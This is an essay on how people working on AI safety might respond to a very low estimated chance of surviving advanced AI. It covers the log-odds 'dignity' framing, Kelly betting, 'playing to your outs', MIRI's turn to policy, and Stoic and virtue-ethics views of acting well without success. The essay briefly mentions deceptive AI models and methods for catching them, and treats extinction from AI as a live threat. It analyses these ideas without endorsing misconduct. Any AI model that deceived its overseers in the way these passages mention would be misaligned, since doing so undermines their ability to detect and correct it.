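This is largest when 0.51/(1+f) = 0.49/(1−f), which gives f = 0.02. You should stake 2% of your money each time.

On this view, humanity's chance of survival is like the gambler's money. People who expect more opportunities later shouldn't stake all of it on a scheme with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of destroying it. They should look for many small gains proportional to what they already have, which log-odds measure. According to the reply, this holds only if people expect further chances to improve the log-odds and can continue until they reach the top of the curve, where further gains matter less. It also requires that they don't expect chances to gain a fixed amount of probability, such as a project that adds five percentage points wherever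 they start.

The need for many opportunities is a problem for anyone who thinks time is short. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* discusses a game in which a player bets coins with a pharmacist to save people's lives. If the pharmacist will play only ten rounds, no strategy beats betting everything every time. Cautious betting does better if the game goes on long enough, but even with 10,000 rounds, the best strategy gives each person only about a 1 in 20 chance of living.

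The same thing happens with the 51% bet. Suppose the gambler will be shot unless she multiplies her money by 1,024 within ten bets. If she stakes 2% each time, she is certain to die, because even ten wins would make her only 22% richer. If she stakes everything each time, she has a 0.12% chance of surviving. With no deadline, staking 2% would typically reach the target after about 35,000 bets. A researcher who expects dangerously capable AI within three years may be closer to the gambler with ten bets.

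That doesn't mean she should look for desperate schemes. The gambler knows her odds exactly and risks only her own life. A researcher can easily mistake a 5% chance for a 51% one, and Yudkowsky's warning about people who overlook the harm from their schemes still applies.

Another commenter pointed out a further difference between probability and money. A gambler with $1,000 and a favourable bet can reasonably expect to have more later, but a well-judged probability of survival already includes the effects of everything you expect people to do later. Suppose a researcher says that humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival and that she is sure ten future projects will each double the odds. Ten doublings would raise 0.1% to about 51%, so she should say 51% now.

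The comparison works better if people are building up humanity's preparedness. This includes trained researchers, reliable tools and trust between governments, all of which people can accumulate and then lose in a reckless gamble. It would also include Yudkowsky's group of trustworthy people who could run large experiments in secret. Someone could then use bits to measure roughly how much a month's work has added to this preparedness, much as a game-playing program gets points for each level it clears although only finishing the game counts as a win.

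According to the reply, log-odds are a substitute for the real long-run aim, the probability of survival. They are worth pursuing in the short run because they reward the moves that a good long-run plan would include, and do so early enough for you to feel the reward. This answers the lottery objection by conceding that a researcher should go by probability when choosing between options like the steady plan and the treaty plan.

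### Two worlds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed a simpler rule, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one that avoids an existential catastrophe. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether log-odds would ever lead to different decisions. They can't if each plan has a single known probability, because the plan with the higher p also has the higher L.

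Another reader took the proposal to be maxipok plus the advice to avoid wishful plans and prepare for helpful surprises. For example, electing a clear-thinking president wouldn't solve alignment, but it would make a warning letter from scientists, like the one Einstein sent Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, more likely to have some effect. This is good advice, but it doesn't depend on scoring work by log-odds.

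Log-odds and maxipok give different answers when a researcher isn't sure how bad things are. Suppose she puts 90% probability on a grim world, where humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, and 10% on a hopeful world, where it is 30%. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. She has a project that would add 0.1 to L in either world.

| World | Her credence | Chance of survival with the project | Gain in percentage points | Gain × credence |
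|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 90% | 0.1105% | 0.0105 | 0.009 |
| Hopeful | 10% | 32.1% | 2.14 | 0.214 |

The project raises humanity's overall chance of survival by about 0.22 percentage points, and about 96% of that gain comes from the world she considers less likely. In expected log-odds, 90% of the gain comes from the grim world, only because she thinks it is more likely.

The difference matters when she has to choose what to work on. Suppose one project would add 0.5 to L, but only in the grim world, and another would add 0.1, but only in the hopeful world. In expected log-odds, the grim-world project is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the hopeful-world project 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so she would choose the first, which scores 45 times higher. But the second would do more than three times as much good, because it adds 0.21 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival, while the first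 adds only 0.06.

She has weighted the hopeful world by its 10% chance instead of assuming it is real, so she isn't relying on a comfortable improbability. The conclusion is also fairly robust. If she lowered her credence in the hopeful world to 1%, that world would still supply about two-thirds of the gain from the project that helps in both.

It matters whether Yudkowsky treats the log-odds of survival as a score or a goal. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* reads him as making them the goal, but he says only that he measures dignity in log-odds. One commenter pointed out that he measures his own wealth in dollars but doesn't necessarily care equally about every dollar.

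Log-odds can help a pessimist judge whether last month's work made progress, or discuss it with a much more hopeful colleague. If they agree that a new method for catching deceptive models is worth a tenth of a bit, they have learned something they would have missed by noting only that her estimate of the chance of survival is still about 0.1%. But to choose her next project, she needs to convert the bits back into probabilities in each world she thinks possible, and weight them by how likely each world is.

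## Objections to the dignity framing, and the proposal to play to your outs

Yudkowsky's post drew hundreds of comments on LessWrong, many of them unhappy. The unhappy readers mostly objected to the phrase "dying with dignity" rather than the log-odds. They thought the phrase would discourage people who were still working and give people who wanted to stop a respectable way to do it.

### Does it demoralise people?

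The commenter AI_WAIFU wrote one of the best-known replies, which began "Fuck. That. Noise." AI_WAIFU said that taking dignity as a goal amounted emotionally to giving up, whatever the odds were. AI_WAIFU wanted a glorious future with a volcano lair, and expected to work much less hard for a dignified death. Yudkowsky had told people to consider the side effects of their actions, but AI_WAIFU thought the most likely side effect of his post was to make readers gloomy and useless. AI_WAIFU thought it better to think carefully about the next move, put on some anime soundtracks and get to work.

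Another reader answered with a story about someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. He later sees that it probably can't be done, but the stakes seem too high for him to admit it. He would do better to accept this and invent flying cars instead. The story is a good reply to someone who refuses to look at the odds, but AI_WAIFU had set the odds aside and was talking about motivation. It is also hard to say what achievable goal would take the place of flying cars for someone who wants humanity to survive.

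Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued against the dignity framing at greater length in his own post. He assumed for the sake of argument that humanity was very probably doomed, and said that no theorem about ideal agents requires anyone to be glum about it. In his example, your mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault, and you have no skill as a burglar. Someone tells you to look for dignified plans, which would help if the installers had made a mistake, but not to get your hopes up about opening the door. Turner thought that trying to get your mother out would lead you to better plans, including better dignified ones, and that you could do this while remembering that you will probably fail. He also feared that people aiming at dignity would slip into "trying to try", a habit Yudkowsky had warned against in 2008.

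By Yudkowsky's definition, a plan is dignified only if it makes success more likely, so looking for dignified plans and looking for plans that succeed have the same aim. The two searches could still turn up different plans, because someone who accepts only plans that would succeed may not bother to find out what kind of problem they face. Turner's own suggestions included training a large number of alignment researchers, building better institutions, and listing the possible miracles to work out what people would need to use each one. None of these would be enough alone. Yudkowsky had recommended much the same preparation, so they mostly disagreed about what to keep in mind while doing it.

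Turner and Yudkowsky did differ on what to tell newcomers. Turner had the impression that Yudkowsky had little advice for people who wanted to start alignment research. Turner would tell them that the situation was bleak and that each of them had a low chance of saving the world. If they still wanted to help, Turner would advise them to master deep learning, because a breakthrough might come later and it would be a waste to have too few people who could develop it.

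The evidence that Yudkowsky's post demoralised anyone is anecdotal. In the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish reported talking to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing. Ladish was fairly sure the effect was real but didn't know how large it was. A reader of Yudkowsky's post said it had brought them to tears.

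Other readers had the opposite reaction. One felt more motivated by the thought that they, their family and any children they might have would die soon. This reader had a well-paid job and now thought that looking for a way to prevent the catastrophe might be more worthwhile. Another asked how they could help besides doing independent alignment research. A third found it healthy to no longer have to believe that the work would succeed, and compared this to noticing one's feet on the ground.

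This evidence is all anecdotal. The people who commented chose to do so, mostly soon after reading, and nobody checked what they did next. A reader who quietly quit would have had little reason to announce it. The stories are also mostly about the forecast rather than the dignity framing. The researcher who lost motivation had repeatedly heard that nothing would work, and the reader with the well-paid job was moved by the prospect of an early death. Either of them might have reacted the same way if Yudkowsky had published his odds without mentioning dignity. The nearest controlled evidence comes from experiments on gloomy messages about climate change.

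One of Yudkowsky's colleagues liked both his post and AI_WAIFU's comment, and advised people to try several framings and keep whichever worked. This makes sense for motivation, because you can tell whether a framing motivates you. But Yudkowsky also wanted his framing to keep people from fooling themselves, and people who have fooled themselves will think their framing is working.

### Playing to your outs

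Ladish objected partly to the wording. When he searched Google for "dying with dignity", he found pages about terminally ill people choosing to end their lives. However Yudkowsky defined dignity, Ladish felt that the word did not make up for the association with dying.

Other readers suggested different wordings. One thought Yudkowsky must have meant the dignity of a soldier who fights to the end, and suggested "die fighting with dignity". Others proposed honour or heroism. Ladish preferred not to mention death. He and two friends, Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix, had been discussing the post when Rose mentioned advice from *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game in which two players compete using decks they have built themselves.

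When a *Magic* player is far enough behind, she should work out which cards could still win her the game, or which cards her opponent might fail to draw, and play as if that were going to happen. These lucky draws are her outs. Losing players are tempted to limit the damage instead, but at that point doing so only makes them lose more slowly.

Suppose a card player has 40 cards left in her deck, and two of them are fire spells that would finish off a weakened opponent. She can defend, which would let her last a few more turns but never win, or attack with everything she has, which would weaken her opponent but leave her exposed. If she attacks, she has a 2 in 40 chance of drawing a fire spell next turn and winning, and with any other card she loses at once. She should attack, because a 5% chance of winning is better than none, and she can do so without believing that she will draw the spell.

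*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* presents its proposal as Yudkowsky's strategy with a different mindset. Ladish wanted people to face the same grim odds just as honestly. But he imagined a *Magic* player as careful and engaged, and he thought a person could keep hoping while looking hard at the probabilities. Thinking about a wonderful future helped him get up in the morning.

People working on AI safety may not know of any outs. Ladish said he didn't, though he was working on things he thought an out might require. Someone in that position should spend most of her time looking for outs, for instance by exploring new alignment methods, finding exceptionally talented researchers, or working on policies that would buy time.

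He was very confident that "dying with dignity" was counterproductive for him and somewhat confident that "playing to your outs" was useful for people like him. He wasn't very confident that "playing to your outs" should replace "dying with dignity" in general.

### What a card player knows

A *Magic* player knows what is in her deck. Several critics thought this made the comparison dangerous, because a researcher does not know all the ways humanity might survive. One recommended imagining somebody screaming this at you until you know it in your bones. If you forget it, you can mistake the outs you have thought of for all your outs, and you may ruin others you never noticed.

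Suppose that humanity has a 3% chance of survival. Of those 3 percentage points, 0.5 come from a possible treaty, 0.5 from the chance that the most careful AI company gets ahead and stays careful, and 2 from developments nobody has foreseen. A campaigner who believes only in the treaty finds a drastic way to double its chance, but this halves all the others. She thinks humanity's chance has risen from 0.5% to 1%, when it has fallen from 3% to 2.25% because the other 2.5 points have shrunk to 1.25.

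Then someone who believes only in the careful company does the same for it. The treaty and the company are both back at 0.5%, and the unforeseen developments have fallen to 0.5%. Humanity's chance is now 1.5%, half what it was before these two people each played to an out. Another critic had this kind of problem in mind when he expected that a hundred people following Ladish's advice without shared leadership would do a lot of random things at cross-purposes.

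People who aim at dignity can't predict surprises either, but the word "dignity" may make them more cautious. One reader compared the plans he thought most promising to cleaning up a program without knowing where its bugs are. Such work helps with many possible surprises and spoils few of them, and it doesn't feel much like playing to a particular out.

A card game also has only one prize. Any win is better than any loss, so a player should give up anything on the table for a tiny chance of winning. Outside the game, a painful measure might be worth taking if it raised humanity's chances of survival by 2 percentage points but not if it raised them by 0.02. Even 0.02 points comes to 1.6 million lives in expectation, which would justify a great deal of pain, but not an unlimited amount. A person who thinks only about winning has no reason to ask where the limit is.

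The phrase "play to your outs" may also encourage people to assume unlikely things because they are comfortable, since a player plans around a card she probably won't draw. Ladish replied that some unlikely things have to happen if humanity is to survive, and that it is legitimate to pick one and work on it. If a plan needs three independent developments, each with a 10% chance, it has a 0.1% chance of working. A researcher who raises one of the three to 20% doubles the plan's chance to 0.2% without assuming anything false.

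Some critics feared that readers would try something violent. Ladish answered that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and wouldn't work. He was a little annoyed at having to say so, and compared it to advising people to stand up to bullies and having to add that they shouldn't murder them. A critic pointed out that doing enormous damage is much easier than solving alignment, so the post could do harm overall even if it misled only a few readers. Ladish thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the example of the cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example is not very reassuring, because the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway still killed more than a dozen people.

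One commenter suggested using both framings, for different purposes. He had gone through a period of mourning and acceptance in October 2017 and thought it had been important, but he didn't want to stay in that mood every hour while getting work done. He expected that many people who had taken in the warnings of the dignity post would then do better work by thinking about their outs. Using both framings seems sensible. Yudkowsky's post warns at length against most of what the critics disliked in Ladish's phrase, though few people who pick up the phrase secondhand will have read those warnings.

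### A reason to stop

The dignity post could also serve as an excuse. One reader took the claim of certain doom literally, without saying whether they believed it, and worked out what followed. They would cancel any arrangement to have their body frozen, and they wouldn't have children for the sake of having grandchildren. They also proposed "civilizational hospice", by analogy with keeping a dying patient comfortable after giving up on a cure. People who want to do good would turn to causes like preventing malaria, they reasoned, because the numbers for extinction risk were "all zero". Apparently as a dark joke, the reader also suggested encouraging other disasters, so that humanity would die before AI could do something worse to it.

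This reader had rounded a small chance of survival down to zero, an error Yudkowsky invited by writing 0%. But the case for hospice is weak even if survival is impossible, because someone might still delay the end. The reader agreed that an extra year would be worth a lot. Even an extra day would be, since across 8 billion people it comes to about 22 million years of life. A child saved from malaria ten years before the end gains ten years, so one day's delay is worth about as much as saving 2.2 million children. Anyone serious about the purpose of hospice would therefore put most of their effort into slowing AI down, if they had any way to do that.

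In her December 2022 post *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, complained that people worried about extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing its development. In a mock conversation in the post, some very ambitious people spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, find it hard and give up. When asked whether they should try to stop the dangerous AI from being built, they reply that they may be arrogant, but they would have to be delusional to think they could coordinate so many people.

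She objected to a double standard in which researchers put enormous effort into overcoming enormous difficulties in alignment but stopped discussing political approaches when they saw similar difficulties there. She wasn't sure that any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea. Campaigners who began organising in 2023 for a pause in AI development went further and made slowing it down their main aim.

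Grace argued that restraint is ordinary by listing valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns, such as human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. None of these, except possibly nuclear energy, had as much money behind it as AI does now. But the list does show that "someone will build it anyway" is often false.

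She also used a game to ask whether rivals really have to race. Each of two players can spend 1 unit to build powerful AI. If the AI is safe and only one player has built it, that player takes the other's 10 units. If it is unsafe, both lose their 10 units, whoever built it. With these payoffs, a player should build regardless of what the other does when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and should not build when it is above 90%. Between those values, each should do whatever the other does.

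The payoffs are invented, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the game suggests that the race depends on what the racers believe about the risk. A player who accepts Amodei's estimate of 25% should build, while nobody should build at Yudkowsky's 95%. A pessimist who could persuade other people of her estimate would therefore help stop the race, even without any new ideas about alignment.

### What MIRI did next

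MIRI's staff denied that they had given up, and some found the accusation exasperating. One compared MIRI to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, and argued that nobody would accuse GiveDirectly of giving up on poverty if it paused its payments after learning that they weren't reaching the poor efficiently. Another said that Yudkowsky and Soares would have described themselves as working on a technical research programme every day in 2020, but not in 2023. Other researchers at MIRI carried on, including three people working full time on a surviving part of the 2017 programme. The leaders didn't know what to do, but they said they would eagerly take up a good idea if anyone had one.

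MIRI found an out in 2023. In its 2024 mission and strategy update, it announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better. If governments wouldn't go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later.

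Until recently, MIRI had thought such an agreement less likely than a technical solution. It changed its mind because it had become more pessimistic about the research, and because politicians and the public took the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than it had expected. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI still considered policy "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of looked worse. It found the outlook "a little less bleak" than a year earlier.

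This resembles the kind of miracle Yudkowsky had told people to prepare for, though MIRI was only partly ready for it. It helped that MIRI's staff had spent years explaining publicly and bluntly why they expected everyone to die, but the group he had wanted for secret experiments would have been no use here. The same events also brought bad news, since GPT-4 was more capable than some of the researchers had expected, and they thought there might be less time left.

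Some people still made a narrower version of the complaint after MIRI changed its plan. One reader of the update thought MIRI was losing heart about research too early, since perhaps only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it, and their failure had not meant that the problem was hopeless. Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote because she thought research was what MIRI did best and should remain a substantial focus. MIRI did promise in the update to continue some research.

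In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. The book describes the default outcome as lethal but the situation as "not hopeless", because people can still prevent anyone from building superhuman AI. MIRI also published a draft international agreement to prevent it. According to MIRI (2025), several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action.

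Critics disagree about whether such a blunt message helps. The Astral Codex Ten blog's *Book Review* describes "incrementalists" who think moderate language keeps them on good terms with governments and companies. MIRI thinks the public is tired of moderate language and might respond to a clear warning.

MIRI's accounts are another way to check whether it gave up. Even after scaling back, it spent $5.4 million in 2022, the year of the dignity post and its lowest annual total between 2019 and 2024. By 2025 it was spending about $7.1 million and had roughly seven people working full time on communication. Organisations can keep spending out of habit long after their leaders have stopped believing in the work, but they less often do what MIRI did, which was to drop the work it was known for and spend two years learning to do something else.

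So these particular people kept going despite a very high p(doom). The dignity framing may not be the reason, because they might have carried on under any slogan, and Bensinger had said MIRI didn't require its staff to use this one.

By September 2026, people inside AI companies were asking for a slowdown. Soon after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Amodei wanted outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

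In 2022, someone might have stopped working on AI safety because they believed nobody with any power would ever consider slowing down. That reason has not held up well, and anyone who left for hospice work because of it would have missed the years in which campaigning became easier. But the appeals don't show that despairing people were right to persist, or that their persistence led to the appeals. Amodei was never one of the despairing, and nobody knows whether he would have written the same essay if MIRI had closed.

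They also don't show that humanity's odds have improved. The companies have called for coordination but not yet achieved it, and the commitment to admit evaluators doesn't oblige either company to slow down. They may also be asking for coordination because their systems have become more dangerous. A town that starts building flood defences because the river is rising may be in more danger than it was before. Someone who gave humanity a 1% chance in 2022 has reason to raise her estimate because powerful people are now listening, and reason to lower it because AI has advanced so quickly since then. Her new estimate could reasonably be higher or lower than 1%.

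## Judging the work by conduct: Stoic and virtue-based answers

In both Yudkowsky's idea of dignity and the idea of playing to your outs, work is valuable for its effect on humanity's chances of survival. A person can also value her work for how well she acts, which she can judge without knowing whether humanity will survive. Yudkowsky came close to this view when he said he was sad that MIRI's research had failed but not that anyone had tried it. Ruby, who helps run LessWrong, asked how a good person lives in such times.

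The Stoics, a school of philosophers that began in Athens around 300 BC, took this idea to an extreme. They held that someone who acts well has everything she needs for a good life, even if everything she worked for fails.

### The archer

Cicero, a Roman politician who was not a Stoic, set out Stoic ethics in *De Finibus*, a dialogue from 45 BC. Cato, who speaks for the Stoics, describes a man trying to shoot an arrow straight at a mark. According to Cato, the man's ultimate end is to do everything he can to aim well, and this corresponds to the highest good in life. Hitting the mark is something for him to select but not to desire.

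A gust of wind can make an archer miss with a perfect shot or hit with a bad one. Hitting the target depends partly on the wind, while shooting well depends on the archer. The Stoics thought happiness, like shooting well, depends on the person.

*Of Archery and Virtue* (Klein, 2014) explains the Stoics' reasoning. Like Aristotle, they believed that a rational person does everything for the sake of her own happiness, meaning a life that goes well rather than a cheerful mood. Ancient readers took Aristotle to say that such a life needs virtue and also some health, wealth and luck. The Stoics said that virtue was enough, and they considered it the skill of living. In their view, someone who uses this skill perfectly has therefore succeeded completely, whatever happens outside her control. Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century AD, wrote that a person with a good conscience already has what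 she wished for and will never regret it.

### What is up to us

Epictetus, a former slave who taught philosophy around AD 100, opens his handbook, the *Enchiridion*, by separating what is up to us from what isn't. Our judgements, impulses, desires and aversions are up to us, while our bodies, property, reputations and positions are not. He called the part of a person that makes these judgements and choices *prohairesis*. Davies (2022) stresses in *Prohairesis, Voluntariness and Virtue* that Epictetus thought nobody could compel it.

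Epictetus gives the example of a trip to the public baths. Before you set off, he says, you should picture the people who splash, shove, insult and steal, and tell yourself that you want both to wash and to keep your prohairesis (your faculty of choice) in good order. If something prevents you from washing, you can still achieve the second aim, as long as you don't lose your temper.

Much less is up to us than people tend to assume. A researcher doesn't fully control even her effort, let alone her results, because illness can take away her ability to work. The Stoics dealt with this by counting only what happens in the mind as up to us. They even disagreed about what walking is. Cleanthes said it was breath that extends from the mind to the feet, while his pupil Chrysippus said it was the mind itself.

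A Stoic should still look after her health. The Stoics called health and wealth "preferred indifferents". They are indifferent because having them makes no difference to happiness, but preferred because a sensible person chooses them over illness and poverty when she can. She usually fails in virtue if she neglects her health, but not if she falls ill despite looking after it.

Life is also a preferred indifferent, so a strict Stoic would have to say the same of humanity's survival. She could work hard to prevent extinction, and would be acting badly if she didn't, but she couldn't call extinction an evil. That is hard to accept for someone who does AI safety work because she thinks extinction would be terrible.

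### Acting with reservation

The Stoics advised people to pursue preferred indifferents "with reservation". Seneca gives examples such as "I shall sail, if nothing occurs". He would also keep a promise to go to dinner if the weather was freezing, but not if it was snowing, because he thought every promise has an unspoken condition that things remain as they were.

*Action with a "Reserve Clause" in Marcus Aurelius* (Robertson, 2013) counts five references to reservation in the Roman emperor's *Meditations*. In one passage, Marcus tells himself to try to persuade people, and to act even against their will if justice requires it. If they stop him by force, he should use the obstacle to practise a different virtue and remember that he acted with reservation.

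On the usual reading, the reservation is part of the wish. For example, I want to be healthy unless Zeus wills otherwise. The Stoics thought everything happens by the will of Zeus, so I can't be disappointed. Either I stay healthy, or I fall ill and Zeus must have willed it.

Brennan (2000), in *Reservation in Stoic Ethics*, argues that a wish like this would give me no reason to do anything, because it will come true whatever I do. The wish to be ill unless Zeus wills otherwise is just as certain to come true, so neither wish would make me eat dinner or keep away from cliffs.

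Moving the condition outside the wish doesn't help. Suppose that if Zeus allows it, I want to eat dinner. Then I don't want dinner until I find out that Zeus allows it, so I won't start cooking. Brennan compares this to predicting that he would want his leg amputated if a mad dog bit it and gave him gangrene, which doesn't move him to amputate it now.

He also finds little support for the usual reading in the texts. Chrysippus said that he would pursue health as long as the future was unclear to him, but that if he knew he was fated to be ill, he would pursue illness. A foot with a mind of its own, he added, would want to get muddy when its owner had to walk through mud. Both are unconditional wishes that change with new information. Seneca attaches conditions to predictions and promises, and he says outright that things turn out as the wise man thought they might, but not always as he wished.

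Brennan concludes that reservation combines an unconditional wish with a conditional forecast. The wise man wants to be healthy tomorrow and believes he will be unless something prevents it. If he falls ill, his wish has failed, but he knew this could happen, so he can drop the wish at once instead of continuing to want the impossible. Epictetus advised parents to remind themselves, while kissing a child, that the child may die tomorrow.

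Brennan's version is more useful to someone who expects to fail. That person can want humanity to survive and work for it without softening her forecast or making her wish conditional, much as a card player can play for a card she doesn't expect to draw. It doesn't support stubbornness either. Brennan's wise man revises what he pursues as events unfold, so a Stoic working on a treaty that collapsed would soon move on to other work.

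The last step is harder to adopt. The Stoics thought it foolish and impious to wish that things had gone differently, because a wise god had arranged them. Without that belief, a person can still see that the wish is futile, but she has no reason to think things turned out for the best. She can also drop a wish after it fails only if she is still alive, so reservation may help a researcher accept a cancelled project or a lost vote, but not a catastrophe that kills everyone.

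### Why aim at all?

Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, found an apparent contradiction in the Stoic position. He argued that every skill has a purpose outside itself. The purpose of medicine is health, and the purpose of navigation is to get a ship to port. If virtue is the skill of living, it too needs an outside purpose, such as health or safety, and that purpose is what makes the skill worth having.

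The Stoics then have two bad options. They can count results as part of happiness, which is Aristotle's view and makes happiness depend on luck. Or they can say that people have two ultimate ends, acting well and getting results, which contradicts their claim that a rational person does everything for the sake of a single end.

Plutarch, writing about 250 years later, made the objection more vivid in *De communibus notitiis adversus Stoicos*. He compared the Stoic to someone who claims that an archer does everything in his power, not to hit the target, but to do everything in his power. He also wondered how people who claimed to follow nature could regard health and strength as indifferent. The modern article *Stoic Values* raises a similar puzzle. If virtue consists partly in choosing some things over others, and all those things are indifferent, it is hard to see why choosing correctly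 is virtuous.

The Stoics replied that some skills, such as acting and dancing, have no purpose outside themselves. Cicero's Cato says that wisdom is like these, and that only an ignorant person would compare it to medicine or navigation.

The Stoics also compared virtue to ball games. Epictetus described Socrates at his trial as a man playing ball with prison, exile and poison. Socrates played carefully and in good form, although he didn't care about the ball itself. Klein connects this to a modern account of games by the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Getting a small ball into a hole from 220 yards away in a single stroke may be a fine achievement, even though nobody thinks it matters that the ball is in the hole. Golfers have to aim at the hole, but the quality of their play doesn't depend on the hole being worth anything.

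Klein thinks most scholars have mistaken Cicero's archer for an ordinary one. On his reading, it was Carneades who compared virtue to archery, and the Stoics answered by describing an unusual archer who intends only to shoot well. Damski (2017), in *Kilka uwag na temat polemiki Plutarcha ze stoikami*, likewise finds that Plutarch's attacks on the Stoics rest on a poor understanding of their doctrine.

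The reply shows that the Stoics weren't contradicting themselves, but it is less convincing as a description of work whose results matter. Golfers can treat the ball as unimportant because it is unimportant, and they have agreed to care about it for an afternoon. A patient's recovery is important. Klein accepts that on the Stoic view a fully rational doctor will do everything possible to cure her patient without desiring that he recover, and that a doctor who does desire to cure him has something wrong with her.

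Aristotle's account of medicine is easier to accept. He distinguished a skill's job from its goal. A doctor's goal is her patient's health, and she is right to want it. Her job is to promote his health as far as possible, which she can do well even if he can't recover. If she does her job well and he dies, she has done nothing wrong, but something bad has still happened.

Popular versions of Stoicism are often closer to Aristotle than to the Stoics. Burton (2022), in *The Metaphor of the Stoic Archer, Explained*, says that the archer should keep caring about the target but understand where his responsibility ends. Sellars, in *Stoicism and the Art of Archery*, is closer to Klein's reading of the Stoics. He compares the Stoics to the Japanese master who taught archery to the German philosopher Eugen Herrigel and told him to stop thinking about hitting the target.

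Most pessimists will probably find Burton's version more believable. It is also less consoling, because it lets them say they did their job but not that nothing of value was lost.

### The tennis player who plays his best

The philosopher William Irvine adapted the archer example for modern readers in *A Guide to the Good Life* (2009). He noted that we only partly control many things, such as the result of a tennis match. A player whose goal is to win can fail through no fault of his own, and will be upset when he does. Irvine advises him to aim instead to play as well as he can. That should make him calmer about losing, and he should win about as often because playing his best is also the best way to win. Irvine gives similar advice to a novelist who expects publishers to reject her.

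In tennis the two goals do amount to nearly the same thing. The player has already chosen his opponent and entered the match, the rules are fixed, and he can see from every point how he is doing, so he has little left to decide except how to play.

The goals can conflict when someone also has to choose what to work on. Suppose a researcher can spend the year on a method she has mastered, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving humanity, or on policy, where she will be slow and clumsy at first but have a 1 in 10,000 chance. If her goal is to perform as well as she can, she may stay with the method, even though policy is ten times as likely to save humanity. MIRI faced a similar choice in 2023 and moved to policy, although it had spent two decades building skill in other work.

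Doing your best can also be a comfortable standard, another form of "trying to try", because nobody else can check whether you meet it. An archer who never checks the target won't find out that her sights are off, and she may feel for years that she is shooting well.

Cicero's archer avoids this danger if we take Cicero literally. The archer does everything he can to aim straight, which would include checking his sights, studying his misses and asking whether he should be shooting at a different mark. Irvine's advice is safe if "the best of my ability" includes all of this. A researcher could then judge herself by whether she chose her project carefully, looked for evidence that it was failing, and changed it when she found some. These are largely under her control, and each makes sense only because she wants the work to succeed.

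### Good will and courage

Kant offers some of the same consolation without calling results indifferent. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a person with a good will who is so unlucky that her greatest efforts achieve nothing. He says her good will would still shine like a jewel, because its worth doesn't come from what it achieves. He adds that a good will, unlike a mere wish, uses every means in its power. So his argument doesn't support someone who meant well but never tried to find out what would help.

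Klein thinks Kant and the Stoics have very similar views about what gives an action its worth. But Kant criticised the Stoics for thinking that virtue was all a person needed. He thought happiness was a separate good, and that a world in which good people suffer lacks something. On his view, an effort can have moral worth even if its failure is a disaster.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that the main act of courage is endurance rather than attack. He gave three reasons. People who endure are usually facing something stronger than themselves, while attackers tend to think they are the stronger side. People who endure are also already in danger, which attackers have yet to face. And endurance takes a long time, while an attack can be over in a moment. Aquinas considered endurance active because the soul holds on to something good, even if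 the body only suffers.

Courage understood as endurance fits long, discouraging work better than the usual picture of courage as attack, but it can't show that the work is worth doing. Aquinas thought that courage needs a just cause, and he quoted Ambrose's warning that courage without justice serves wickedness. He also counted recklessness as a vice. His best example of endurance was the martyr, who dies rather than give up the faith. The martyr expects eternal life, and so has more hope to sustain him than someone who expects only extinction.

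In his 1936 lecture *Beowulf: The Monsters and the Critics*, J. R. R. Tolkien described a courage that expects no such reward. In Norse myth, the gods and their human allies will fight the monsters at the end of the world and lose. Tolkien quotes the scholar W. P. Ker, who wrote that the gods are on the right side, though not the winning one, and think "defeat is no refutation". Tolkien thought this theory of courage was the great contribution of early northern literature.

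Ker is right that a victory for the monsters would show that they were stronger, not whether the gods should have resisted them. But defeat doesn't show that the losers were right either, because people have fought bravely to the death for terrible causes.

Tolkien saw another danger in this spirit. People who come to admire hopeless stands may throw away a real chance of success. In *The Homecoming of Beorhtnoth* (1953), he discussed an Old English poem about the Battle of Maldon, fought in 991. The English commander holds a narrow causeway against a Viking army, then lets the Vikings cross so that the two sides can fight on equal terms. He is killed and his men lose. Tolkien admired the men who stayed to die beside him, but blamed the commander for risking their lives and his country's defence for his own honour.

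### Protest that will change nothing

Thomas Hill's *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (1979) considers protest that seems pointless if judged by its results. A person sees a serious injustice and could denounce it, but the people responsible won't listen. Speaking up is risky for her, and it may barely affect others or do them as much harm as good. Some people think she should still speak, because one can't stand by silently. Others think the gesture is foolish and suspect that she only wants to feel or look morally pure.

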